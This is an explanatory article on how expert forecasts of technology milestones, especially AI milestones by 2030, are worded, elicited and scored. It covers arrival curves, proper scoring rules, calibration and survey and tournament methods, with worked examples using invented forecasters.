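# Expert forecasts of technology milestones by 2030: how they are elicited, worded and scored, and how much confidence they deserve

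## What a dated technology forecast says

A dated technology forecast gives the probability that a technology will reach a stated level by a fixed date. People have made roughly this kind of forecast since at least the 1960s, on subjects including weather prediction, vaccines and electricity supply. Many recent ones concern artificial intelligence, and a good share of those use 2030 as the date.

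A dated technology forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a rule for judging the outcome. For example, an analyst might give a 20% chance that, by 31 December 2030, at least one commercial plant will have made green hydrogen (hydrogen split from water with renewable electricity) for less than $2 a kilogram over twelve months, according to the cost figures of a named energy agency. Forecasters call the event a milestone, meaning a stated technological achievement that either has or has not happened by the date. The resolution criteria are the written rules for judging the outcome, and to resolve a question is to settle it as yes or no once the outcome is known. The horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it refers to, so a forecast made in December 2026 about the end of 2030 has a horizon of four years.

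If any of the four is missing, nobody can say afterwards how good the forecast was. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and repeatedly found such gaps. A 1967 forecast put installed power in the European Economic Community at 370,000 megawatts in 2000, which is precise enough to mark right or wrong. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 has dates but no clearly defined event, because its makers never specified how accurate "reliable" meant. Even a precise forecast is hard to score if the data are poor. Another 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but the two sources that could have settled it disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and older.

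The probability was the part most often missing. Forecasters wrote "possibly" or "likely" instead, or gave no indication of their confidence. Muehlhauser points out that someone whose predictions come true half the time has a fine record if they were 50% confident in them, but a poor one if they were 90% confident.

A current question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows how much drafting it can take to define the event being forecast. AGI usually means AI that roughly matches people in all areas, but the term has no agreed definition, so whoever writes the question must supply one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.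 Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The date is 2100, and the question resolves yes if more than half of the institute's own panel vote that such a system exists.

The meaning of a forecast also depends on which stage of a technology it refers to. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first existence of a capability from its wide deployment, and both from measurable effects on society. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the last, so one person's "AGI by 2030" and another's "no major labor impact until 2045" can both turn out right. Similarly, the first plant to produce hydrogen at a cost under $2, an ordinary market price under $2, and a steel industry that has switched fuels are separate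 milestones, possibly decades apart.

Some questions also include a condition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. The answers therefore exclude any delay a large war might cause, and a reader who wants the unconditional probability has to adjust for that.

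### The arrival curve

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that a milestone will be reached by 2030 presumably has some view about 2029 and 2035 too. The full forecast is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone will have been reached by the end of that year, and the 2030 figure is one point on it. If T is the unknown arrival date, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). It never falls, because a milestone once reached stays reached.

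Here are two invented forecasters on the hydrogen milestone.

| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 9% | under 1% |
| 2030 | 20% | 2% |
| 2034 | 37% | 16% |
| 2038 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 66% | 96% |
| 2060 | 85% | over 99% |

A journalist could report A's belief as "20% by 2030" or as "median 2038", which means the breakthrough is as likely as not to arrive by 2038. The first sounds like news about this decade and the second like news about the next, though both describe the same belief. The median alone also doesn't determine the probability for 2030. B has the same median as A but gives only a 2% chance of arrival by 2030, because B is much surer that the breakthrough will come close to 2038.

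The curve also shows how the forecast should change as the years pass. If 2030 ends with no cheap hydrogen and A has learned nothing else, the 20% that A had placed on the years up to 2030 drops out, and the remaining 80% has to be scaled up to 100%. A had placed 17% on 2031 to 2034, so the chance of arrival by 2034 becomes 17 out of 80, or 21%, and the median moves from 2038 to about 2042. A forecaster whose median keeps moving later may only be adjusting for the years that have passed without the technology arriving.

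A curve need not reach 100%, since some milestones may never happen. A median year that assumes the milestone will happen is therefore easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute first asks its panel for the probability of AGI before 2100, and then for the likely year *if* it does arrive by then. A panelist who answers 80% to the first question and gives a median year for the second is forecasting a 40% chance of AGI by that year. The panelist's full curve crosses 50% in a later year.

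Published forecasts usually give only a few points on the curve of probability over time. A blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These figures imply only that the probability for 2030 is between 25% and 50%. Surveys also collect only a few points. Grace and her co-authors got three from each respondent, each a probability paired with a year. Half of the respondents were given the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years. The other half were given the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. A "by 2030" figure from such a survey can therefore come from a fitted curve, for a year that no respondent was asked about.

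Because a single point can easily mislead, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points, such as the years by which the probability reaches 20% and 80%, rather than the median alone. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) goes further and reports its respondents' combined curve in two tables, one giving the year for each probability and the other the probability for each year.

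### Too slow and too sure

Forecasters can misjudge the pace of progress, expecting more than occurs (too fast) or less (too slow). They can also be overconfident, giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the record supports, or underconfident, which is the reverse. A sceptic who gives a 3% chance to milestones that then happen is both too slow and overconfident. In ordinary speech, people confuse the two errors and tend to use "overconfident" for enthusiasts who promised too much.

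All four combinations are possible. In the table below, someone gives the same probability to each of 20 milestones.

| Probability given to each | Number that happened | Pace | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 of 20 | too slow | overconfident |
| 97% | 12 of 20 | too fast | overconfident |
| 60% | 18 of 20 | too slow | underconfident |
| 40% | 2 of 20 | too fast | underconfident |

It is also possible to be overconfident with no error of pace at all. Say a forecaster gives 95% to ten milestones and 5% to ten others, and seven of the first group happen and three of the second. The forecasts implied ten arrivals in total, and ten is what came. But the 95% forecasts came true 70% of the time and the 5% forecasts 30% of the time, so this person had far less ground for certainty than the numbers implied. The name for what is missing is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities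 and how often the events happen. (The labels strain when the record lands on the far side of 50%, as when someone says 30% and most of the milestones arrive. The error of pace is then the more useful thing to report.)

Misjudging the pace of progress shifts the whole arrival curve too far left or right, while overconfidence makes it too steep. If cheap hydrogen arrives in 2030, the medians of A and B will both have been eight years too late, but A gave a one-in-five chance of arrival by 2030 and B gave one in fifty.

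One such surprise proves little, since events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen. The sceptic in the first row of the table gave 20 milestones a 3% chance each, and five arrived. If those chances were right and the milestones were independent of each other, that many would arrive by luck about once in 4,000 tries. Milestones on one list are seldom independent, so this is weaker evidence against the sceptic's forecasts than that figure suggests.

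### Where the forecasts come from

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), from the research group AI Impacts. It has run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Grace's *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the survey's methods, her team writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI publication venues, two at first and six since 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the team collected the latest round's answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Grace and her co-authors warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled forecasters.

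Tournaments are meant to supply that skill. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, argued over their forecasts for months. Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month and can put the same question to the same people again. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, compared with the 15 minutes that ESPAI takes.

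Anyone can forecast on public platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, which combine the entries by formula or through a market price. The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenarios, also runs an open yearly survey. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group says it found it useful to register its 2025 forecasts in advance and compare them with what happened.

A scenario can give dates for future events without giving probabilities. The best known is *AI 2027*, which describes very fast AI progress. Its co-author Eli Lifland also gives his own median date for AGI, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, developed with the OECD, and note that experts disagree on which is most likely.

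Company leaders make forecasts in essays and interviews. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes one from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system "powerful enough" to build its own successor without human help. The forecast includes an event, a date and a probability, but does not specify who would judge whether a system is "powerful enough", or how.

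*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll asking Anthropic's staff and US adults what they expect AI to be able to do by 2030. If 40% of respondents in such a poll expect a milestone, that doesn't mean it has a 40% chance of happening. If every respondent's estimate of its probability rose from 45% to 55%, the share who "expect" it would go from 0% to 100%.

### Who uses them

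Sarma and colleagues list the users of forecasts as government officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital, laboratory leaders planning research, and research funders. Some forecasts are made for a more specific purpose. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered three rounds of questions about the probability and severity of harm from 24 AI risks from 2025 to 2030, to help decide which risks to deal with first. Muehlhauser's employer makes long-range forecasts about its own grants, partly to find out whether such forecasting works.

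One objection is that nobody, not even an expert, has a valid technical basis for such numbers. Grace answers that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that rushes a technology or regulates it carefully is already acting on some view of its future benefits and harms. She prefers the guesses of many well-informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is deciding. She treats the numbers as rough estimates that should prompt closer study, and does not claim that they are reliable.

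Sarma and colleagues object that an official who learns an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They want more questions of the form "how likely is this if we do that?" They also want planners to prepare for fast AI progress without first agreeing on the odds, as defence staffs do for a crisis over Taiwan.

Which part of the curve matters depends on the user. For a safety regulator who needs three years to write rules for hydrogen plants, it matters whether the figure for 2030 is A's 20% or B's 2%. For a utility considering a pipeline that will run for forty years, the later years matter more. B gives near certainty of cheap hydrogen by 2045, while A still gives a one-in-three chance that there will be none by then.

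## How forecasts of dated events are scored

A regulator choosing between A's 20% and B's 2% for cheap hydrogen by 2030 would like to know which of them has been more accurate in the past. That takes a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious formula rewards forecasters for misreporting what they believe. It gives them the probability they put on whatever happened, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. Someone who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, but someone who says 5% scores 0.80, and saying 0% would score 0.83. Under this formula, the best strategy is always to move the forecast to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.

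A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report the probabilities they actually believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea, in 1956.

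### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time scores 1. (Brier's original version adds the squared gap for "no" to the squared gap for "yes", which doubles every figure. If a source gives 0.5 as the score for always saying 50%, it uses that version.)

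The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is again better in this form, but Metaculus and many others drop the minus sign so that higher is better.

Both rules are proper, and the proofs are short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The Brier score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. The expected logarithmic score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below q, zero when p equals q and positive when p is above q, so an honest forecast also minimizes this expected score.

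Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a forecast 10 percentage points off the true probability, q, adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, wherever on the scale it falls. Even a forecaster who knows q has an expected score of q(1 − q).

### The cost of a wrong 2%

The two scores differ most when a forecaster gives a very low probability to something that then happens.

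| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 |
| 0.2% | 0.996 | 6.21 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance receives a Brier penalty of about 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, and a forecast of 0.2% would have added only about 0.04. Under the logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, every tenfold cut in the probability adds about 2.3 to the penalty.

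Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If a milestone has a 2% chance, for example, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than one of 5%. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from cases like this that nobody should use it to compare forecasts of rare events. That conclusion is too strong for milestones with probabilities between 10% and 90%, but the warning is fair for probabilities near zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score when the user needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

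Under the logarithmic score, a single 0% forecast for an event that then happens brings an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. Neither score is right for every purpose, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Whoever runs the comparison should therefore pick the score before seeing the outcomes.

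### How a proper score stops being proper

A proper score can stop being proper when someone converts it into another number or attaches a prize to it. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a "Brier Index", (1 − √Brier) × 100%, which gives perfect foresight a score of 100% and constant 50% forecasts a score of 50%. They first described the index as proper, but corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. For a single question, the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which has the same flaw as the die example. The problem shrinks quickly as questions are added, and with ten independent questions the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one.

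Awarding a prize only to the winner can distort forecasts. Niall MacKay, a mathematician who has run football forecasting tournaments in a university department for years, explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) that under this rule a player in second place with a few matches left should exaggerate their forecasts and hope for luck. The remedy is to collect all the forecasts before the first match.

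Forecasters can also improve their average Brier score by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that someone with an average of 0.09 should skip any question whose true probability, q, is between 10% and 90%. Even if they know q exactly, their expected score on that question is q(1 − q), which is above 0.09. A technology forecaster who answers only the easy half of a list will look better than a colleague who answers all of it.

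### Splitting the Brier score

Two more invented forecasters, C and D, assess the same ten milestones, five of which are reached by the deadline. C gives each milestone an 80% chance. D gives a 90% chance to five of them, four of which are reached, and a 20% chance to the other five, one of which is reached. C's Brier score is 0.34 and D's is 0.165.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to break such scores into parts:

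Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty.

To calculate them, put forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the fraction of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, is the squared gap between each group's fraction and the overall fraction, averaged the same way. Base uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall fraction. With N forecasts in all, and n events in a group with stated probability p and observed fraction g, the formula is

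Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(p − g)² − (1/N) Σ n(g − f)² + f(1 − f).

| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.165 |

C has a single group, with 80% stated and 50% observed, so C's miscalibration is 0.3² = 0.09. C's discrimination is zero because the group's observed fraction is also the overall fraction. In D's 90% group, 80% of the events happened, a squared gap of 0.01. That group holds half the forecasts and the 20% group was exactly right, so D's miscalibration is 0.005. The observed fractions in D's two groups, 80% and 20%, are each 30 points from the overall 50%, so D's discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09.

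If C learned from this and gave every milestone a 50% chance, the score would improve to 0.25 but no further, because C doesn't know which milestones are more likely. Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct afterwards, but discrimination requires knowledge of the subject.

Rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, show the reverse case, in which forecasts are informative but badly calibrated. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) splits the scores of day-ahead forecasts for 86 days in the summer of 2016 into components. The European weather centre's model, among the best in the world, scored 0.266, where lower is better. That is 0.066 for miscalibration, minus 0.044 for separating wet days from dry ones, plus 0.244, the score for forecasting the season's actual frequency of rain every day. The model therefore did worse than that constant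 forecast, but without its miscalibration it would have scored 0.200. An expert on a technology can likewise be well informed and still score worse than a crude average until someone recalibrates the expert's probabilities.

Murphy's split is exact when forecasters use a few round numbers. If everyone gives a different probability, the analyst has to choose how to group the forecasts, and the choice matters a good deal. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew calibration charts for another set of Niamey forecasts using nine, ten and eleven equal groups, and the three charts looked very different. Their own method forms the groups automatically, assuming that events given higher probabilities should not happen less often. Other proper scores can be split in a similar way, a result that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) attributes to Bröcker in 2009.

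### The recalibration line

Miscalibration is squared, so it doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. C would have had the same 0.09 for saying 20%, which would have underestimated the pace of progress instead of overestimating it. Subtracting the observed fraction from the average forecast, a quick check that Hoessly describes, shows the direction. C's average was 30 points too high, and D's, at 55%, was 5 points too high. But this check can't detect overconfidence. For example, the earlier forecaster whose 95% and 5% forecasts came true 70% and 30% of the time has an average error of zero.

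The recalibration line measures both errors:

logit(observed frequency) = a + b × logit(stated probability).

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a = 0 and b = 1. If a is negative, events happen less often than stated, so the forecasts are too fast. If a is positive, they are too slow. A forecaster is overconfident if b is below 1 and underconfident if b is above 1. The forecaster with the 95s and 5s has a = 0 and b = 0.29.

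| Stated probability | How often it happens if a = −1, b = 1 (too fast) | How often it happens if a = 0, b = 0.5 (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 75% |
| 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 10% | 4% | 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 13% |

The two errors are almost impossible to tell apart at 90%, and only lower forecasts separate them. A reader therefore can't tell from a list containing only confident predictions of success whether the forecaster expects too much progress or is merely too sure. C's record has this problem because its ten forecasts at 80% supply only one point, which isn't enough to determine a line. The forecaster in the last column has an a of zero, but on a list of long shots will see more arrivals than forecast, so the forecasts will turn out too slow. The value of a gives the direction of error at 50%, but a reader also needs b for other parts of the scale.

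An analyst fits the line by logistic regression of the outcomes on the logits of the stated probabilities. For D, this gives a = −0.31 and b = 0.77, which suggest that D expects milestones slightly too early and is slightly overconfident. These estimates are too unstable to use as feedback for D, because they depend heavily on single outcomes. If one fewer of the 90% milestones had arrived, b would be 0.50, and if one more had arrived, b would have no finite estimate.

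### Quantities and arrival dates

Many forecasts give a whole range of possible values, for a cost in 2030, say, or the year in which a milestone arrives. An arrival curve is really a long row of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible deadline, and it is possible to score it as such. The ranked probability score takes the Brier score at each of several deadlines and averages them. The continuous version adds up the squared gaps over all possible deadlines:

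∫ (F(t) − 1{T ≤ t})² dt,

where F is the forecaster's curve, T is the actual arrival date and 1{T ≤ t} equals 1 once the milestone has arrived and 0 before.

For forecasters A and B, averaging over the six deadlines for which their hydrogen forecasts are known (2028, 2030, 2034, 2038, 2045 and 2060) gives these scores:

| Cheap hydrogen arrives in | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 2038 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

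B's steeper curve earns the better score if their shared median is right, and costs B more if the hydrogen comes eight years early. (A different set of deadlines would weight the years differently, so the scorer should fix them in advance.)

The logarithmic score also works for dates. It depends only on the forecaster's probability density at the actual date, so a forecaster who put most of the probability on 2037 gets no credit for being close if the milestone arrives in 2038. The ranked probability score does give credit for near misses. Metaculus uses the logarithmic version and adds a small uniform probability to every forecast, which limits the penalty for a complete miss.

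The quantile score suits answers like those of the ESPAI respondents who filled in years for 10%, 50% and 90%. If someone gives 2050 as their 90% year, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the milestone arrives after 2050, or 0.1 for each year it arrives before. Arrival in 2060 gives a penalty of 9, and arrival in 2040 gives a penalty of 1. The score is proper because moving the answer one year later adds 0.1 to the penalty if the milestone arrives before the stated year and subtracts 0.9 if it arrives after. These balance when the chance of arriving before is 90%, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by giving their actual 90% year. For a median, both weights are 0.5, so the penalty is half the error in years.

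Interval coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value. For 80% intervals, it should be about 80%. Coverage is a useful check on calibration but a poor score by itself, because a forecaster can get close to 80% by making eight of every ten intervals wide enough to include any future date and the other two so narrow that they will almost certainly miss. The interval score discourages this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for missing, which for an 80% interval is ten times the distance missed. Lower scores are better. If a milestone arrives in 2042, an interval of 2028 to 2040 scores 12 + 20 = 32, and an interval of 2028 to 2045 scores 17.

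### Dates not yet reached

Suppose there is still no cheap hydrogen at the end of 2034. The arrival date is unknown, but the answer for each of the 2028, 2030 and 2034 deadlines is no. Over those three deadlines, A scores 0.06 and B 0.01. The logarithmic score can use the same information. A had given a 63% chance of no arrival by the end of 2034 and B 84%, so the penalties are −ln(0.63) = 0.46 and −ln(0.84) = 0.17. Metaculus does much the same with outcomes beyond a question's range, scoring them as a yes-or-no forecast on whether the value would fall outside it. B's lead could still disappear if cheap hydrogen hasn't arrived by 2045, because B gave that outcome only a 4% chance and A gave it 34%.

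Scoring each question as soon as its outcome is known favors forecasters who give high probabilities. A question about the end of 2030 can resolve yes on any day before then, but it can usually resolve no only at the deadline. In 2028, nearly every settled question on a 2030 list will therefore be a yes, and someone who gave 95% to everything will score very well. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If the site averaged scores only up to the moment of resolution, forecasters could gain by predicting nearly 100% in the early years, when the question can only resolve yes, and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages scores over the question's whole planned life and enters zeros for the time after an early yes. For a published list of milestones, the simplest protection is to choose the scoring date in advance and score every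 milestone whose deadline has passed by then, leaving out those reached ahead of a later deadline.

### Baselines

Whether D's 0.165 is a good score depends on how predictable the events were. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities expects a Brier score of 0.25 if each event has a 50% chance of happening, and 0.09 if each has a 10% chance. People who forecast rare events therefore get better scores with no more skill. Muehlhauser similarly notes that low scores come more easily in sport and weather, where data are plentiful, than in forecasting new social movements.

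A baseline is the score that a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. Analysts often compare a forecaster with the baseline using a skill score, 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline score), which is positive for anyone who beat the rule. Against the rule "always say 50%", D has a skill score of 0.34 and C has a skill score of −0.36.

That rule is easy to beat on most lists, but some others are harder. A base-rate forecast gives every milestone the frequency with which similar milestones arrived in the past. That frequency has to come from earlier lists, because nobody could have known in advance that half of the milestones on C and D's list would be reached. A "no change" forecast gives every milestone a 0% chance, so its Brier score is the fraction that arrive. On C and D's list that is a very poor 0.5, but on a list where one milestone in twenty arrives it is 0.05, which most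 experts would struggle to match. In VN1, a forecasting competition held in 2024, few entrants beat the no-change model, according to Foresight (2025). Simple rules also did well against the participants in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

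Trend extrapolation assumes that the past rate of change will continue. If green hydrogen cost $5 a kilogram in 2026 and the price had been falling by 8% a year (both figures invented), the trend would reach $2 in 2037. The scatter of past prices around the trend would then give a probability of reaching $2 by 2030, presumably a small one. An expert who says 20% is in effect claiming to know of something that will speed up the decline, and the comparison with the trend tests that claim. The analyst has to write down the trend before the outcome is known, because someone who knows the outcome can usually find a stretch of past data that predicts it.

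Market prices are another demanding baseline, and comparing forecasts with them can reveal copying. On ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark that compares AI systems with people, some models received the current market forecast along with the question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts it received. Its decent scores are therefore almost no evidence of its own forecasting ability.

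Baselines are hardest to set when the forecasters answered different questions. The superforecasters on ForecastBench gave their answers in mid-2024, and newer AI models answer newer questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It has since announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' answers have not been updated since 2024 and that the adjustment becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection has merit. MacKay, who has no stake in the dispute, thinks there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events.

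### How little ten outcomes prove

C gave each of ten milestones an 80% chance, and five arrived. If 80% had been the true probability for each and the milestones were independent, five or fewer would have arrived about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that 80% was too high, but it doesn't establish by how much. Five or fewer would arrive 15% of the time if the true probability were 70%, and 37% of the time if it were 60%. Dependence between the milestones would weaken the evidence further.

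Showing that one forecaster is better than another is even harder. D's score beats C's by 0.175, a huge margin by the standards of forecasting tournaments. To get an upper limit on how much such a gap varies by luck, MacKay divides the typical (root mean square) difference between the two people's forecasts by the square root of the number of questions. For C and D, that limit is 0.43 ÷ √10, or 0.14. The gap is only 1.3 times the limit, and statisticians usually want it to be about twice as large as the variation from luck.

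Smaller differences in skill take many questions to detect reliably. MacKay compares a forecaster who is always 10 points off with one who knows the true probabilities, on questions where each outcome has a 50% chance of coming true. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. Over ten questions, the same calculation gives 38%. MacKay won the department's 2010 World Cup tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002 over a colleague who had been copying the bookmakers' odds, and attributes the win to luck.

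## How the way a question is put changes the answer

Scoring rules take a forecaster's stated probability as given, but that probability depends partly on how the question was asked. In the 2023 ESPAI, a change of wording made a 69-year difference to the date by which researchers gave full automation a 50% chance. Differences between respondents mattered much less. For example, those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

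### Four ways to collect forecasts

In a one-off survey, people answer once and alone. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found email addresses for 92% of them, about 20,000 people. In a pilot, it offered payment to one random group of 1,003 and nothing to another. After comparing response rates, it decided to offer everyone $50. Replies came from 2,778 people, or 15% of the working addresses. Each got a random subset of the questions, so a question about one specific task drew only about 250 answers. Authors with over 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average person on the list.

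The fourth round, in December 2024, used the same six venues. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. The 2023 round was larger, although AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

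Someone who misreads a question in a one-off survey never finds out. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again, which lets them correct misunderstandings. Anonymity should keep a famous professor's opinion from carrying more weight than the arguments for it deserve.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a recent MIT study of harms up to 2030, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, each expert picked the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, first for a world that adds no new AI safeguards and then for one that adds pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in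 losses within five years. In October the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous written reasons for them, and could revise their own answers. The researchers repeated this in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

Without new safeguards, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%.

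The scale may have affected these figures. An expert with no opinion who spread the points evenly across the five levels would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest averages in the study. Every expert used the same scale, so there is no way to tell how much this mattered. The researchers also had some choice in where to set the thresholds. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They warn that small changes to such definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. They also note that their panelists are specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters. Later rounds opened with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which saves time but makes it easiest to leave them unchanged.

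A forecasting tournament adds rewards and open argument. The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a summary that Bridget Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Over several stages, it rewarded participants for careful forecasts, good explanations, persuading others and updating their own views. Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that their beliefs barely converged. So months of debate don't guarantee agreement, although they do give people time to work out what a question means. An organizer also can't pay for accuracy on a 2030 forecast until after 2030, and few participants will live to be paid for a forecast about 2100.

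The eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated panel, ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. If the panel's answer to a repeated question changes, the likely reason is that members have changed their minds. ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so a change could also come from different people answering. (When the survey expanded from two venues to six in 2023, this had no notable effect on opinions.)

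In repeated surveys, the way the date is stated also affects how answers compare between rounds. ESPAI asks some respondents about a fixed number of years ahead, such as ten, so each round covers different calendar years. A panel question about "the end of 2030" keeps the date constant, but its horizon gets shorter with each round, so a falling probability might mean only that less time remains.

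### Filling in years or filling in probabilities

ESPAI randomly assigns half its sample to give years and the other half to give probabilities. The two halves should have roughly the same beliefs, so any large difference between their answers comes from the question format. AI Impacts published the median answers from 2023, before any curve fitting, in a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski. The "all occupations" column applies the same standard, better and more cheaply than human workers, to whole occupations instead of tasks.

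| What respondents filled in | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
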